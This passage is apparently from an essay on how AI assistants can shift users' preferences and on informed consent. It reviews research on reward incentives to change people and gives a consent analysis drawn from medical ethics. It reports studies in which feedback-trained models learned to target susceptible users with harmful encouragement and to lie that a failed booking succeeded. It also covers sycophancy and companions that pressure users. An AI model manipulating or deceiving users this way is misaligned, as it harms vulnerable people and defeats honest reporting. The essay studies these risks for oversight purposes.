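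The ability to revise a preference separates good schools from indoctrination much better. A good school teaches pupils to check what their teachers tell them, and successful therapy leaves people able to manage without the therapist. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) wants AI systems to work similarly, by asking questions as Socrates did and leaving the judgement to the user. Such an assistant might ask Ben what he wants his partner to understand and then let him write the message. Many people who need a reply quickly would find this tiresome. But the scripts do the opposite of what Koralus wants, because Ben gets no evidence that he can write his own messages if he never writes any. Similarly, if Dora thinks people are dull and never meets any, she gets no evidence that she might be wrong.

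Here too, love looks like an exception. Parents can't decide to stop loving their children, yet nobody thinks that makes their love suspect. A better test is whether a person can still notice evidence against a preference and act on it. People in love can often tell when they are being lied to, especially if they have friends who will point it out. This is much harder for someone whose partner has driven those friends away. Even this test can miss small manipulations. The martini lover who read the planted articles was manipulated by their friends, but can still change their mind and order a drink the next evening.

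Profit is the least reliable of the three. Sunstein thinks manipulation is more objectionable the more self-interested the manipulator's motives are, and he compares it to theft because it often takes people's time or money without their consent. But teachers and therapists are also paid, and when someone falls in love, the person they love gains the most. The friends who posted the articles gained nothing.

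It helps to ask more narrowly whether the influencer would gain even if the change left the person worse off. A piano teacher would not gain for long, because pupils who learn nothing will leave. A therapist who charges by the session has mixed incentives, because good results attract new clients but clients who recover stop coming.

| | Would the person endorse the process? | Can they revise the result? | Would the influencer gain even if they lost? |
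|---|---|---|---|
| Good schooling | Usually, though partly because of the schooling | Yes | Rarely |
| Indoctrination | Often, because of the indoctrination | Hardly | Often |
| Therapy | Usually | Yes, if it works | Sometimes |
| Falling in love | Unclear | To some extent | Sometimes |
| Ben's wish for scripts | Probably not | Not while he never writes | Depends on the developer's business |
| Dora's view that people are dull | Probably not | Not while she never meets any | Possibly, though nobody caused her isolation |

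The answers can conflict. Noggle mentions a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that improves her ability to think for herself. She may resent the trick when she discovers it, but she can now judge well whether she likes the subject. An overseer should object to what the teacher did without trying to change the student's new interest.

Ben has no such compensation. He would probably object to the hints if he saw them together, and relying on the scripts keeps him from finding out whether the hints were right. This is enough to doubt that his preference is his own, whether or not anyone profited. But if the assistant's training or the developer's income rewards his self-doubt, the same thing is probably happening to many other users, and nobody could discover that by asking Ben or reading his transcripts.

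## Working out when a system gains by changing what its users want

Training can reward an assistant for making users like Ben doubt themselves even if nobody at the company wants it to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how this happens. It starts from the observation that most AI training methods treat a person's preferences as fixed, although preferences change and the AI's behaviour can change them.

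### A model in which the person can change

AI researchers commonly describe a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the action affects the state of the world, and the system receives a reward, a number that rates the step. The aim of training is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest total reward.

Carroll and colleagues add the person to this description. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

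- *S*, the possible states of the outside world;
- Θ, the possible states of the person, which cover whatever affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions;
- *A*, the actions open to the system;
- *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s*′ and the person from θ to θ′;
- *R*(θ, *s*, *a*, *s*′), the score that a person in state θ would give to that action and its result.

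An ordinary decision process has no θ. Adding θ means that one action can have several scores, because a person can judge the action by the standard they have now, used to have, or may come to have. People can also judge situations in which they would think differently. For example, someone who has never joined a cult can have a firm opinion about being kept happy in one.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

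In the main example, a system can show Bob a conspiracy theory or do nothing. If it shows him one, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. Otherwise, he has his original views. By his original standard, a step with a conspiracy theory scores −100 and a step without one scores +10. By his changed standard, they score +100 and −100 respectively.

Suppose the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory at each of three steps. The first step scores −100 because he still has his original standard. By the second step his standard has changed, so the second and third steps each score +100. The total is 100, compared with 30 if the system had left him alone.

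| Steps | Always showing conspiracy theories, scored by Bob at the time | Always showing them, scored by the original Bob | Never showing them, scored either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 100 |

The first exposure scores 110 points less than doing nothing, but each later one scores 90 more. The system therefore does better by leaving Bob alone over two steps, but by converting him over three or more.

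Bob's example has only one state of the outside world, so the formulas can leave it out. The score at the time is *R*(θ₀, *a*₀) + *R*(θ₁, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₂, *a*₂) + …, where θ₀ is Bob's state at the start. The original Bob's score is *R*(θ₀, *a*₀) + *R*(θ₀, *a*₁) + *R*(θ₀, *a*₂) + …. The only difference is that the original Bob's score uses θ₀ at every step.

Neither formula contains a term for changing Bob, but a training process that keeps whatever produces the highest total can still learn to convert him, as it could learn any other move that raises the total. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained on clicks come closest to scoring people by their standard at the time, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

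Defending this way of scoring on the grounds that Bob is better off, with one bad day and then many good ones, assumes that the two Bobs' scores are on the same scale and that it makes sense to add them up. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. Giving more weight to the original Bob's objection doesn't solve the problem either. If his penalty were −1,000, converting him would still produce a net gain after thirteen steps. If he could raise the penalty whenever the period got longer, the changed Bob could demand the same right and raise his own scores in return.

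### Looking less far ahead

Bob would be safe if training added up rewards over only two steps. But Carroll and colleagues show that shortening the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards, does not always work.

A shorter horizon rules out slow forms of influence and gives the system less time to make up any initial losses from faster ones. But it can also leave out later harm. A clickbait headline may get more clicks today and make readers trust the site less tomorrow. A system that optimizes only for the next step will choose that headline, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

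Similarly, a hint that Ben writes badly may get little approval when he reads it but lead him to spend a month gratefully asking for scripts. Training that scores each reply separately doesn't reward the hint for those later requests, but training on long-term use does. Scoring each reply separately still wouldn't discourage flattery, because people may like it as soon as they read it.

### Eight ways to choose a standard

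Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by every standard the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because never showing him conspiracy theories is best by his original standard, while always showing them is best by his changed one. If Bob wanted the same thing before and after the change, such as accurate weather forecasts, the designer could provide it. Otherwise, the designer has to decide which standard to use.

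The researchers compare eight ways of deciding, using several examples. In one example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he is living as a poet, he will dislike it.

| Objective | Standard that counts | Bob, who starts with his original views | Derek |
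|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's standard at each moment | Convert him, over three or more steps | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The standard they end up with | Convert him | Push him, except at the last step |
| Initial reward | The standard they start with | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Natural shifts reward | The standards they would have had without the system | Leave him alone | Push him |
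| Constrained real-time reward | Their standard at each moment, but the system may not alter how it develops | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | Their present standard, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Push him |
| Privileged reward | One standard that the designer considers correct | Depends on the standard | Depends on the standard |
| ParetoUD | Every standard they could come to have | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

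Final reward is appealing because people often understand an experience better afterwards, but it gives the system the most freedom to change them. Suppose a user asks for help eating healthily, and the assistant soothes their worries until they are content with fast food. The assistant has done well by the user's final standard. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training assistants on human judgements resembles this objective, since people judge an answer after it may have persuaded them.

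Scoring by the initial standard can still leave a reason to change someone, as Derek's case shows. His ambition is satisfied only if he becomes a poet, so the assistant pushes him into a life he will dislike, and keeps pushing after he has begun to dislike it.

This objective can also lock in a bad starting point. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, showing him conspiracy theories scores +100 at every step, whatever he comes to think later. If he returned to his original views, the system would still score highest by showing him another theory, which would convert him again. Retraining the system on new ratings might not help, because by then Bob would be asking for more conspiracy theories. Similarly, if a developer trained an assistant to satisfy the preferences Ben has today, it would keep writing his messages even if he later wanted to write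 them himself.

Under two of the objectives, the system leaves both Bob and Derek alone. The constrained objective forbids any influence on how a person's standard develops, so it would also stop a therapy chatbot from helping someone out of a harmful way of thinking. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, permits influence but requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing by every standard the person could come to have. If several policies qualify, the system must choose one that no other qualifying policy beats by one standard without being worse by another.

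This gives everyone Bob might become a veto. Suppose a short course on weighing evidence would score +20 by Bob's original standard and −150 by his changed one, compared with +10 and −100 for doing nothing. The course fails the test because it scores worse than doing nothing by the standard Bob would hold as a conspiracy theorist, even if he isn't one and could become one only through the system's own influence. Doing nothing always passes, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it may often be the only policy that does. *Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD on the same grounds.

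Whether an objective has failed also depends on who is judging. The researchers count pushing Derek as undesirable but accept that readers may disagree. He wants to be a poet even though he knows it may make him unhappy, and some people would thank an assistant for holding them to such an ambition.

### Training that found the susceptible users

Bob's example proves that an incentive can exist, but not that real training would produce a system that follows it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that had already had safety training. They trained it further on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, these users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or theft,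 and approved if it encouraged them. The chatbot learned to encourage them within a few rounds of training.

The researchers then had only 2% of the simulated users give this kind of feedback. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. The model learned to encourage the 2% and continued to give everyone else appropriate advice. The training did not change its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

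Safeguards helped only partly. Adding safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, though it improved the test scores. Using another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data worked better in some settings. In another, where the assistant had to book a ticket and the booking failed, it learned to lie that the booking had succeeded when trained without the filter, and to talk users out of booking when trained with it.

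Williams and colleagues decided how their simulated users would respond, so the experiment can't show how many real people reward an assistant for harming them. It does show that a model can learn in training to single out such people if they exist. In most settings, though, the model exploited users' existing wants rather than creating new ones. The setting closest to Bob's involved users who were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and who gave higher ratings later if they had tried it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The researchers call this setup unrealistic. They also tried training over longer conversations, but the training was too unstable to show whether this makes manipulation worse.

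Later evidence from commercial developers is mixed. OpenAI's GPT-4o update flattered people, but the preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not favour disempowering answers. Neither case shows whether an assistant treats susceptible users differently. An overseer could test for that by sending the same request once as a user who seems confident and once as a user full of self-doubt, then comparing the replies.

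### Limits on how far a system may change someone

An assistant that people use every day can hardly avoid influencing them, so another approach is to allow influence within limits. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose that a system should pursue people's well-being only through policies that meet five conditions:

- the system does not create too much conflict between a person's short-term wants and their longer-term goals and values;
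- the person, looking back, does not regret too much how things went;
- the person's preferences do not shift too far or too fast because of the system;
- factual errors that affect the person's preferences do not grow;
- the less certain the system is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open.

If Ben writes better than he thinks, his assistant has probably broken the rule about factual errors. The condition about looking back would not detect this problem, because it relies on the standard the person ends up with, as final reward does. The limit on how far his preferences may shift is therefore very important.

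That limit compares Ben with how he would have developed under a baseline, such as having no assistant. Let Δₜ be the distance at step *t* between his expected preferences with the assistant and his expected preferences under the baseline. There are two requirements:

- at every step, Δₜ stays below a maximum, δ;
- the sum Δ₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ and so on never exceeds a total budget, *B*.

These formulas don't quite do what Kanwal and Tran want. Suppose the hints shift Ben's preferences by 2 points on the first day and his preferences then stay the same. Δₜ is 2 every day, so the sum reaches 100 after fifty days although he changed only once. The budget therefore penalises lasting changes most, including good ones, such as a love of reading that a pupil gets from a tutor. The maximum is meant to limit how fast Ben changes, but it limits how far he may be from the baseline on any one day. To limit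 speed, an overseer would have to compare each day's Δₜ with the previous day's.

To use the limit, an overseer would need a way to measure preferences, a definition of the distance between them, a baseline, and values for δ and *B*. Kanwal and Tran leave these open and say that choosing them involves moral commitments as well as facts.

The baseline is especially difficult to establish because nobody can observe Ben both with and without the assistant. Experiments that randomly assign people to an assistant can measure its average effect, but an average can hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If an assistant shifted 2% of its users by 50 points and left the rest alone, the average shift would be only 1 point.

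The right baseline also varies. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system it might be a human tutor. If someone is already addicted, a baseline of no intervention would make helping them recover look like excessive influence. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers whole populations, where changes in the environment and people's social ties also matter. If all of Ben's friends began sending polished messages written by an assistant, he might lose confidence even without using one himself. Comparing Ben as a user with how he would be as a non-user would then understate assistants' effect on him.

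Even measuring a change in one person's preferences is hard, because people give inconsistent answers without anyone trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked 404 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and the same six choices came up twice in every session. On average, people changed their answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult. Some seemed to have simplified how they decided, while others seemed to vary at random.

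If Ben answered one question in ten differently after a month, the overseer could not conclude that the assistant had changed him. Asking him the same questions twice on the same day would give a rough idea of how much of that difference is noise, because his values are unlikely to change that quickly.

### What the numbers leave open

Carroll and colleagues describe a case mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. While she is tired, a nudge scores −100 and being left alone scores +10. Once she has energy, a nudge scores +100 and being left alone scores −100.

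Many people who would protect Bob from conspiracy theories would want the trainer to nudge Diana. A formula that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike, so by these people's standards it gets at least one wrong. Others would side with the tired Diana, who has asked to be left alone and may be entitled to that.

One objection is that the scores omit something important, such as the fact that conspiracy theories tend to be false. A designer could improve the model by adding this, along with whether Bob or Diana would endorse the process that changed them, but would first have to decide that truth and endorsement matter, and how much. The model helps an overseer see that the moral choice is whose standard to use when adding up the scores, but the overseer has to make that choice on other grounds.

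More information sometimes resolves the conflict. If Ben learned that his partner had loved his clumsy messages, he might drop the changed standard himself. Derek's case is harder because he isn't missing any facts. Before he becomes a poet, he knows the life may make him unhappy, and he wants it anyway. Afterwards, he knows what it is like and wants to stop. His preferences conflict because he has come to value different things.

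Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences can't be the target for an assistant with a wide range of tasks, because they change over time and between contexts. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that there may be no common scale for weighing those values. This helps explain why information can't settle Derek's case, because he could know exactly how unhappy he will be and still not know how much happiness a poem is worth.

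They propose holding an AI system to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and having everyone affected negotiate those standards. One standard might forbid an assistant to undermine people's confidence so that they keep needing it. That would rule out the hints to Ben without anyone having to decide which Ben's scores count. It is less clear what a good assistant should do when Ana asks for her fortieth script, and people who disagree about relationships would probably disagree about that too.

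The person may also have a view about the change itself. In Carroll and colleagues' model, people score what the system does, but they can't directly score a change in their own standard. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding such scores to represent people's autonomy better. For Derek, that would mean asking him, before the assistant starts encouraging him, whether he wants it to make him a poet even though he may then wish he weren't one. His answer would count for a lot if he understood the question and felt free to say no.

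## Checking whether the user's consent is informed and voluntary

Suppose the assistant asks Derek whether it may push him to become a poet, and he says yes. His answer shows what he wants, but it also gives the assistant permission. Consent is an act by which one person permits another to do something that would otherwise wrong them, and merely liking the result doesn't have that effect. A nurse who vaccinates a sleeping patient wrongs her, even if the patient wanted the vaccination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, many philosophers follow Heidi Hurd in regarding consent's power to make such acts permissible as a kind of moral "magic".

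People consent to particular things under particular descriptions. A man who lets a doctor touch him as part of a cancer examination hasn't agreed to any other touching. A thumbs up isn't this kind of consent, because it comes after the reply and doesn't specify what the user permits. Ben comes closer to consenting when he asks for a script, but he is permitting the assistant to write a message, not to wear down his confidence.

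### Going along and authorising

The standard analysis of informed consent comes from medicine. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp note that writers usually list five elements: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent itself. They think this list describes hospital and court rules better than it defines consent, since a doctor who needs an operation may understand it without any disclosure. On their account, people give informed consent when they intentionally authorise something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from other people's control.

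To authorise a treatment, a patient has to understand that they are giving someone the right to act and accepting some responsibility for the result. A patient who submits to a doctor's orders as a child submits to a head teacher hasn't done this. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, the users who disowned messages they had sent may have gone along with the assistant without authorising the messages, though people can also regret what they properly authorised.

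Faden and Beauchamp distinguish real authorisation from consent that merely satisfies an institution's rules. In one of their examples, 19-year-old Carol decides after years of thought to give her twin sister a kidney, in a state where patients must be 21 to consent to surgery. Her consent is real but has no legal effect. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient did not.

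Clicking "I agree" before using a chatbot is consent in the sense that it satisfies a rule. Faden and Beauchamp would prefer rules that produce more real consents, reject fewer of them, and accept fewer agreements that aren't real. Requiring a single click lets almost everyone through, including Ben. A long test before every script might stop Ben, but it would also stop Ana, who understands what she is doing but wouldn't want to spend time on a test.

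They use the term "informed consent" only for medicine and research, which don't include helping someone write to a partner. But the reasons for demanding careful consent can apply elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the need grows with the risk, with how much the decision depends on personal values, and with how strong the professional's conflicts of interest are and how little supervision they have. So a companion that someone talks to every night, from a company that earns more the longer they talk, needs much more careful consent than a spelling correction, which hardly needs any.

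### What a developer would have to disclose

Courts have used three standards for what doctors must tell patients: what doctors usually mention, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what this patient would want to know given their own values. The first is hard to apply to AI developers, who have no settled custom. Under the second, a reasonable person asking an assistant about a quarrel would surely want to know that it tends to take the user's side. Under the third, Ben would also want to know that the assistant kept casting doubt on his writing.

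Long-term effects are harder to describe because they are gradual, differ between users and are partly unknown. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues. The kind of chatbot use that researchers assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but they may have used it more because they were lonely. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 183 people to either chat with a companion or play word games daily for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Users who wanted social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and users who saw it that way reported larger effects on their dealings with people. Four weeks later, the word games had been more habit-forming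 than the companion.

An honest notice to Dora might therefore say that in trials of about a month, companion chatbots made little difference to most people's loneliness, that some users came to want them more while enjoying them less, and that nobody knows what years of daily use will do. It couldn't say that the chatbot will make her lonelier.

Such gaps in knowledge don't prevent consent. Bioethicists generally accept that patients can give informed consent to a new drug whose side effects nobody has discovered yet, but not if the doctor conceals a known side effect. By the same reasoning, a developer needn't predict what will happen to Dora, but should tell her about any pattern it has found in its own data.

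### Whether notices work

Developers usually put such information in terms of service, which most people click past. Reading the terms would give users little power. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, a paper on consent and social robots, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) point out that users must accept these contracts as written or go without the product, and that courts seldom interfere with bad ones.

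People notice short, prominent notices, but the most common kind, a label saying that a message is AI-generated, has almost no effect on how persuasive the message is. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read a message about a public policy that was labelled as written by an AI or by a human expert, or was not labelled. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change the size of the shift.

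In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a more informative notice. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Some saw no notice, some saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and others saw both the label and the chatbot's actual instructions. The instructions included the position it would argue for and its method, and told it to hide its aim.

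| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and instructions | 6.3 points |

Participants learned nothing new from the label, since at least 98% in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. Those who saw the instructions did learn something new, and they argued back more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and that a notice's honesty depends on the company that writes it.

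Warnings about sycophancy have been less successful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to an assistant about a real conflict. The researchers had told the assistant to treat the user's actions as justified. A banner saying that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. A second banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong, and a third added that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings made people trust the assistant less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return. But people felt just as understood, and the warnings did not significantly change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends.

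The contrast is less sharp than the title suggests. The warnings lowered trust, perceived objectivity and the wish to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The stronger warning lowered people's belief that they were in the right by 0.09, though the data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.20 or a rise of up to 0.02. The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect they cared about, which is within that range, so the study doesn't rule out a useful effect. Even so, an overseer can't rely on a warning banner to protect anyone's judgement.

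The notice that worked described what the chatbot was trying to do in that conversation, while the sycophancy warnings described what it "may" do. People can accept a general warning and still think that this time the assistant agrees with them because they are right. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), people solved problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. One participant noticed that the more sycophantic chatbot had only validated their ideas, but thought their own prompts might be the reason. The topic may also matter, since it is probably easier to discount an argument about a policy than reassurance about oneself.

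Ben's case is difficult because if the hints came from training, the developer has no instruction to disclose. It could instead publish how often the assistant discourages users from writing for themselves, or show Ben the hints in his own conversations. Nobody has yet tested whether either approach works as well as disclosing instructions.

Reminders that a companion is not human assume that users don't already understand this, which is doubtful. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes a "dual consciousness", in which people know that a chatbot can't care about them but feel connected to it anyway. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* presents the view of Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them. They worry that a reminder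 could make an isolated person feel more alone and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They base this opinion on other research rather than a trial, but it is a good reason to test such reminders before sending them to people in distress.

### Consent as a waiver

The philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill would say that much of this effort starts from a mistaken picture of consent. According to *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), a review of their 2007 book, they object to treating a doctor as a container of information that flows through a conduit into the patient. Patients interpret what they hear, doubt it and draw their own conclusions. If consent required transferring all the relevant information, a patient might need a medical degree to give it.

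Manson and O'Neill, in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, propose instead that people use consent to waive particular obligations, prohibitions and rights. Surgeons normally have a duty not to cut people open, and a patient who consents waives that duty for one operation. What the patient needs to know depends on what they are waiving, so heart surgery requires more explanation than taking a pulse. Bromwich and Millum (2013) likewise argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything the other party ought to disclose.

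An overseer who takes this approach has to ask what claims users have against a developer. Ana has no claim that an assistant should not write her messages, just as she has no such claim against a greeting card company. The assistant doesn't need her to waive anything, so it hardly matters whether she consented to the scripts, though other claims are more serious.

| What the user can normally claim | Whether the user can waive it |
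|---|---|
| The assistant tells the truth | Yes, for role play or fiction that the user recognises as such |
| The developer keeps conversations private | Yes, for uses that the user knows about |
| The assistant doesn't pressure the user | Perhaps, for a purpose the user has chosen, such as exercising |
| The assistant doesn't mislead users about their own abilities | Hardly, because users can't knowingly accept a false belief about themselves |
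| The developer takes reasonable care for users' safety | Not simply by using the product |
| The user can stop | Probably not |

Dora can let a chatbot say it missed her, just as a theatre audience lets an actor say he is a king. Ben never waived his claim to honest comments about his writing, and liking the scripts doesn't count as waiving it. The claim to reasonable care resembles one that Berzuk and colleagues find in the law on bars. Because a bar profits from drinking and alcohol makes people less cautious, it has a duty to protect its customers even though they ordered the drinks. Users also can't waive anyone else's claims. If Ana's partner would object to her pasting private messages into an assistant, Ana's consent doesn't resolve the objection.

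On Manson and O'Neill's waiver account, patients need access to information about risks if they suspect abuse, but don't necessarily have to understand every risk beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a doctor who sees that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk should explain it again, even if the first explanation was honest and clear. An assistant that can tell Ben is mistaken about his writing has a similar reason to correct him.

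A person can also lose autonomy without anyone violating a claim. If Ana slowly lost confidence in her writing even though the assistant never misled or pressured her, it would not have lacked any consent it needed. An overseer who wanted to step in would have to argue that doing so was for her own good.

### Freedom to refuse and to leave

Consent also has to be voluntary. Philosophers usually define coercion as a threat to make someone seriously worse off, and few chatbots make such threats. Medical practice is stricter, and even a threat of slight pain invalidates consent. Some companions would have trouble meeting this stricter standard. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users described companions that said they needed the user and made their love conditional on how much the user put into the relationship. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept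 asking whether she really did or only stayed because he met some need of hers. Participants felt responsible for their companions' well-being. These accounts come from people who had such trouble, so they don't show how common it is.

Telling people that they may stop is often not enough to make their consent voluntary. Berzuk and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people doing a dull task knew they could quit at any time. When they tried to, a robot urged them to continue, and almost half obeyed. Physically present robots tend to influence people more than characters on a screen do, so the proportion may be lower for chatbots. Still, an overseer should check what happens when people try to leave, as well as whether there is a button for leaving.

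Dora has nobody else to talk to, which raises the question of whether her consent is voluntary. A lack of good alternatives doesn't by itself make consent involuntary. A patient whose only hope is an unpleasant drug can still consent to take it. Some philosophers hold that consent fails only when the offer itself unfairly removes options. On this view, Dora can consent to her first evening with the chatbot even though she is lonely. Her consent a year later is more doubtful if the chatbot has made human company seem not worth the trouble. A user quoted in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on AI companions, said that getting most of what they wanted from a chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet their expectations.

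### Users in crisis and minors

Competence means being able to perform a particular task, so people can be competent to decide one thing but not another. It can also vary over time. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of someone with bipolar disorder who can't make treatment decisions while acutely manic but can at other times. They describe competence as a matter of degree, although institutions have to set a threshold.

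A user in crisis may be able to decide that they want company, but not whether to stop taking their medication or send a message that will end a marriage. An assistant can respond to the request for company without treating the person's agreement to anything drastic as settled. A consent box the user ticked months earlier, while calm, doesn't change this. Berzuk and colleagues also cite the argument that vulnerability isn't fixed and that design can increase it. A company whose product makes people more vulnerable can't rely on the consent they give in that state.

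Children and teenagers may understand a single AI answer well but not how a long attachment to an AI could affect them. In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) surveyed 344 users of Character.AI, a platform for talking to invented characters and simulated celebrities. Bhat argues that users can rarely see how a character was made or tuned, which prevents informed consent. Bhat also argues that adolescents are especially at risk because their identities and ideas about relationships are still forming.

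Asking a parent, the usual solution for children, works less well for an AI companion than for a kidney operation. A parent can learn about the operation and watch over it, but doesn't know what a companion will say, and teenagers like companions partly because they are private. Users in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* valued support that didn't require permission or an appointment. Requiring a parent's consent before every difficult conversation could therefore cut off someone who has nobody else to tell. Some users also felt guilty about leaving the chatbot or having relationships offline. A parent's permission can't make that guilt acceptable, so an overseer should rely less on consent for minors and more on how the companion behaves.

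### Consent over months and years

A single agreement at sign-up covers only what the person could reasonably have had in mind. Assistants change under the same name. Someone who agreed to use ChatGPT in March 2025 had not agreed to the flattering version that OpenAI released in April. Users' habits change too. Ana may have agreed to occasional help with wording, but not to consulting the assistant before every message.

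Researchers who store tissue samples face a similar problem. *Towards a Design Toolkit of Informed Consent Models Across Fields* contrasts broad consent, in which donors agree in advance to any future research, with dynamic consent, in which a digital platform tells them about new projects and lets them choose. Bhat proposes "dynamic consent scaffolding" for AI companions. It makes more sense to ask users to renew their consent when something important changes, such as the model's behaviour or how much they rely on it, than to ask every day, because they would soon stop reading the question.

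Asking for consent again would help Carla, who already has doubts and might say no. It would do little for Ben unless he were also given new information.

People can also consent in advance. Psychiatrists call one version a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that patients use these contracts to agree to involuntary admission or treatment in a future crisis, and can't revoke them during that crisis. Dutch law explicitly provides for them. Gergel and Owen (2015), in *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, argue that someone who knows what mania will do to them may find this the most rational course, even though it may be traumatic.

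Many people with the condition agree. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed answers from 565 people: 82% supported such contracts and 12% rejected them. Most supporters said that severe illness distorted their thinking, and one wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." But 40% of those who rejected the contracts said their thinking when unwell was valid. Only about 6% of the people the researchers contacted completed the survey, so the level of support among patients in general is uncertain.

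There is a strong case for following the patient's earlier wishes here, because patients often know both states from experience and return to their earlier view when they recover. The case is weaker if the patient is competent when they later resist. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* points out that many proposed contracts would apply to patients who are probably still legally competent at that point.

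Carla is competent on Monday, when she wants a script, even though she planned on Sunday to write for herself. But a contract that makes an assistant refuse to write a message is much less intrusive than one that lets a hospital detain her. She has no right to a script, and she can still write the message herself or ask a friend. If she sets up the refusal herself, knows from experience what Mondays are like and can cancel it the following Sunday, the assistant may reasonably follow her earlier instruction, except in emergencies.

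Derek wants the opposite kind of contract, one that would keep pushing him into a change he may come to regret. Before he agrees, he can't fully understand what living as a poet will be like. Some philosophers think people can still consent to such an experience if they know how little they understand it, so Derek can authorise the assistant to start pushing him. But if he later asks it to stop, he will be competent, not temporarily ill, and will know more than he did when he agreed. Medical researchers must let participants withdraw regardless of what they signed, and the assistant should likewise stop when Derek asks.

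Even if he comes to love being a poet, whether his consent is valid depends on what he understood when he agreed and whether he could have stopped at any point.

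## When a well-informed person still wants to hand over judgement

Ana wrote to her partner for years before she had an assistant, and knows she could do it again. She has read through the assistant's old scripts and found nothing in them to suggest that she writes badly. She went a month without them and was glad to have them back. Now she wants the assistant to go beyond wording and decide whether she should raise a grievance, when to forgive and how long to wait before replying, because she finds these decisions tiring and thinks the assistant decides better than she does.

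Some users already go further than this. Sharma and colleagues describe a group who called Claude "Master" or "owner", asked its permission for basic decisions and told it "I submit". The researchers say they don't want to pathologise adults who cede authority, though they see a potential for harm, especially without informed consent or adequate safeguards. Their data can't show how many of these users were role-playing, or how many would still want such a relationship if they passed every check described so far. A case like Ana's is clearly possible, but nobody knows how common it is.

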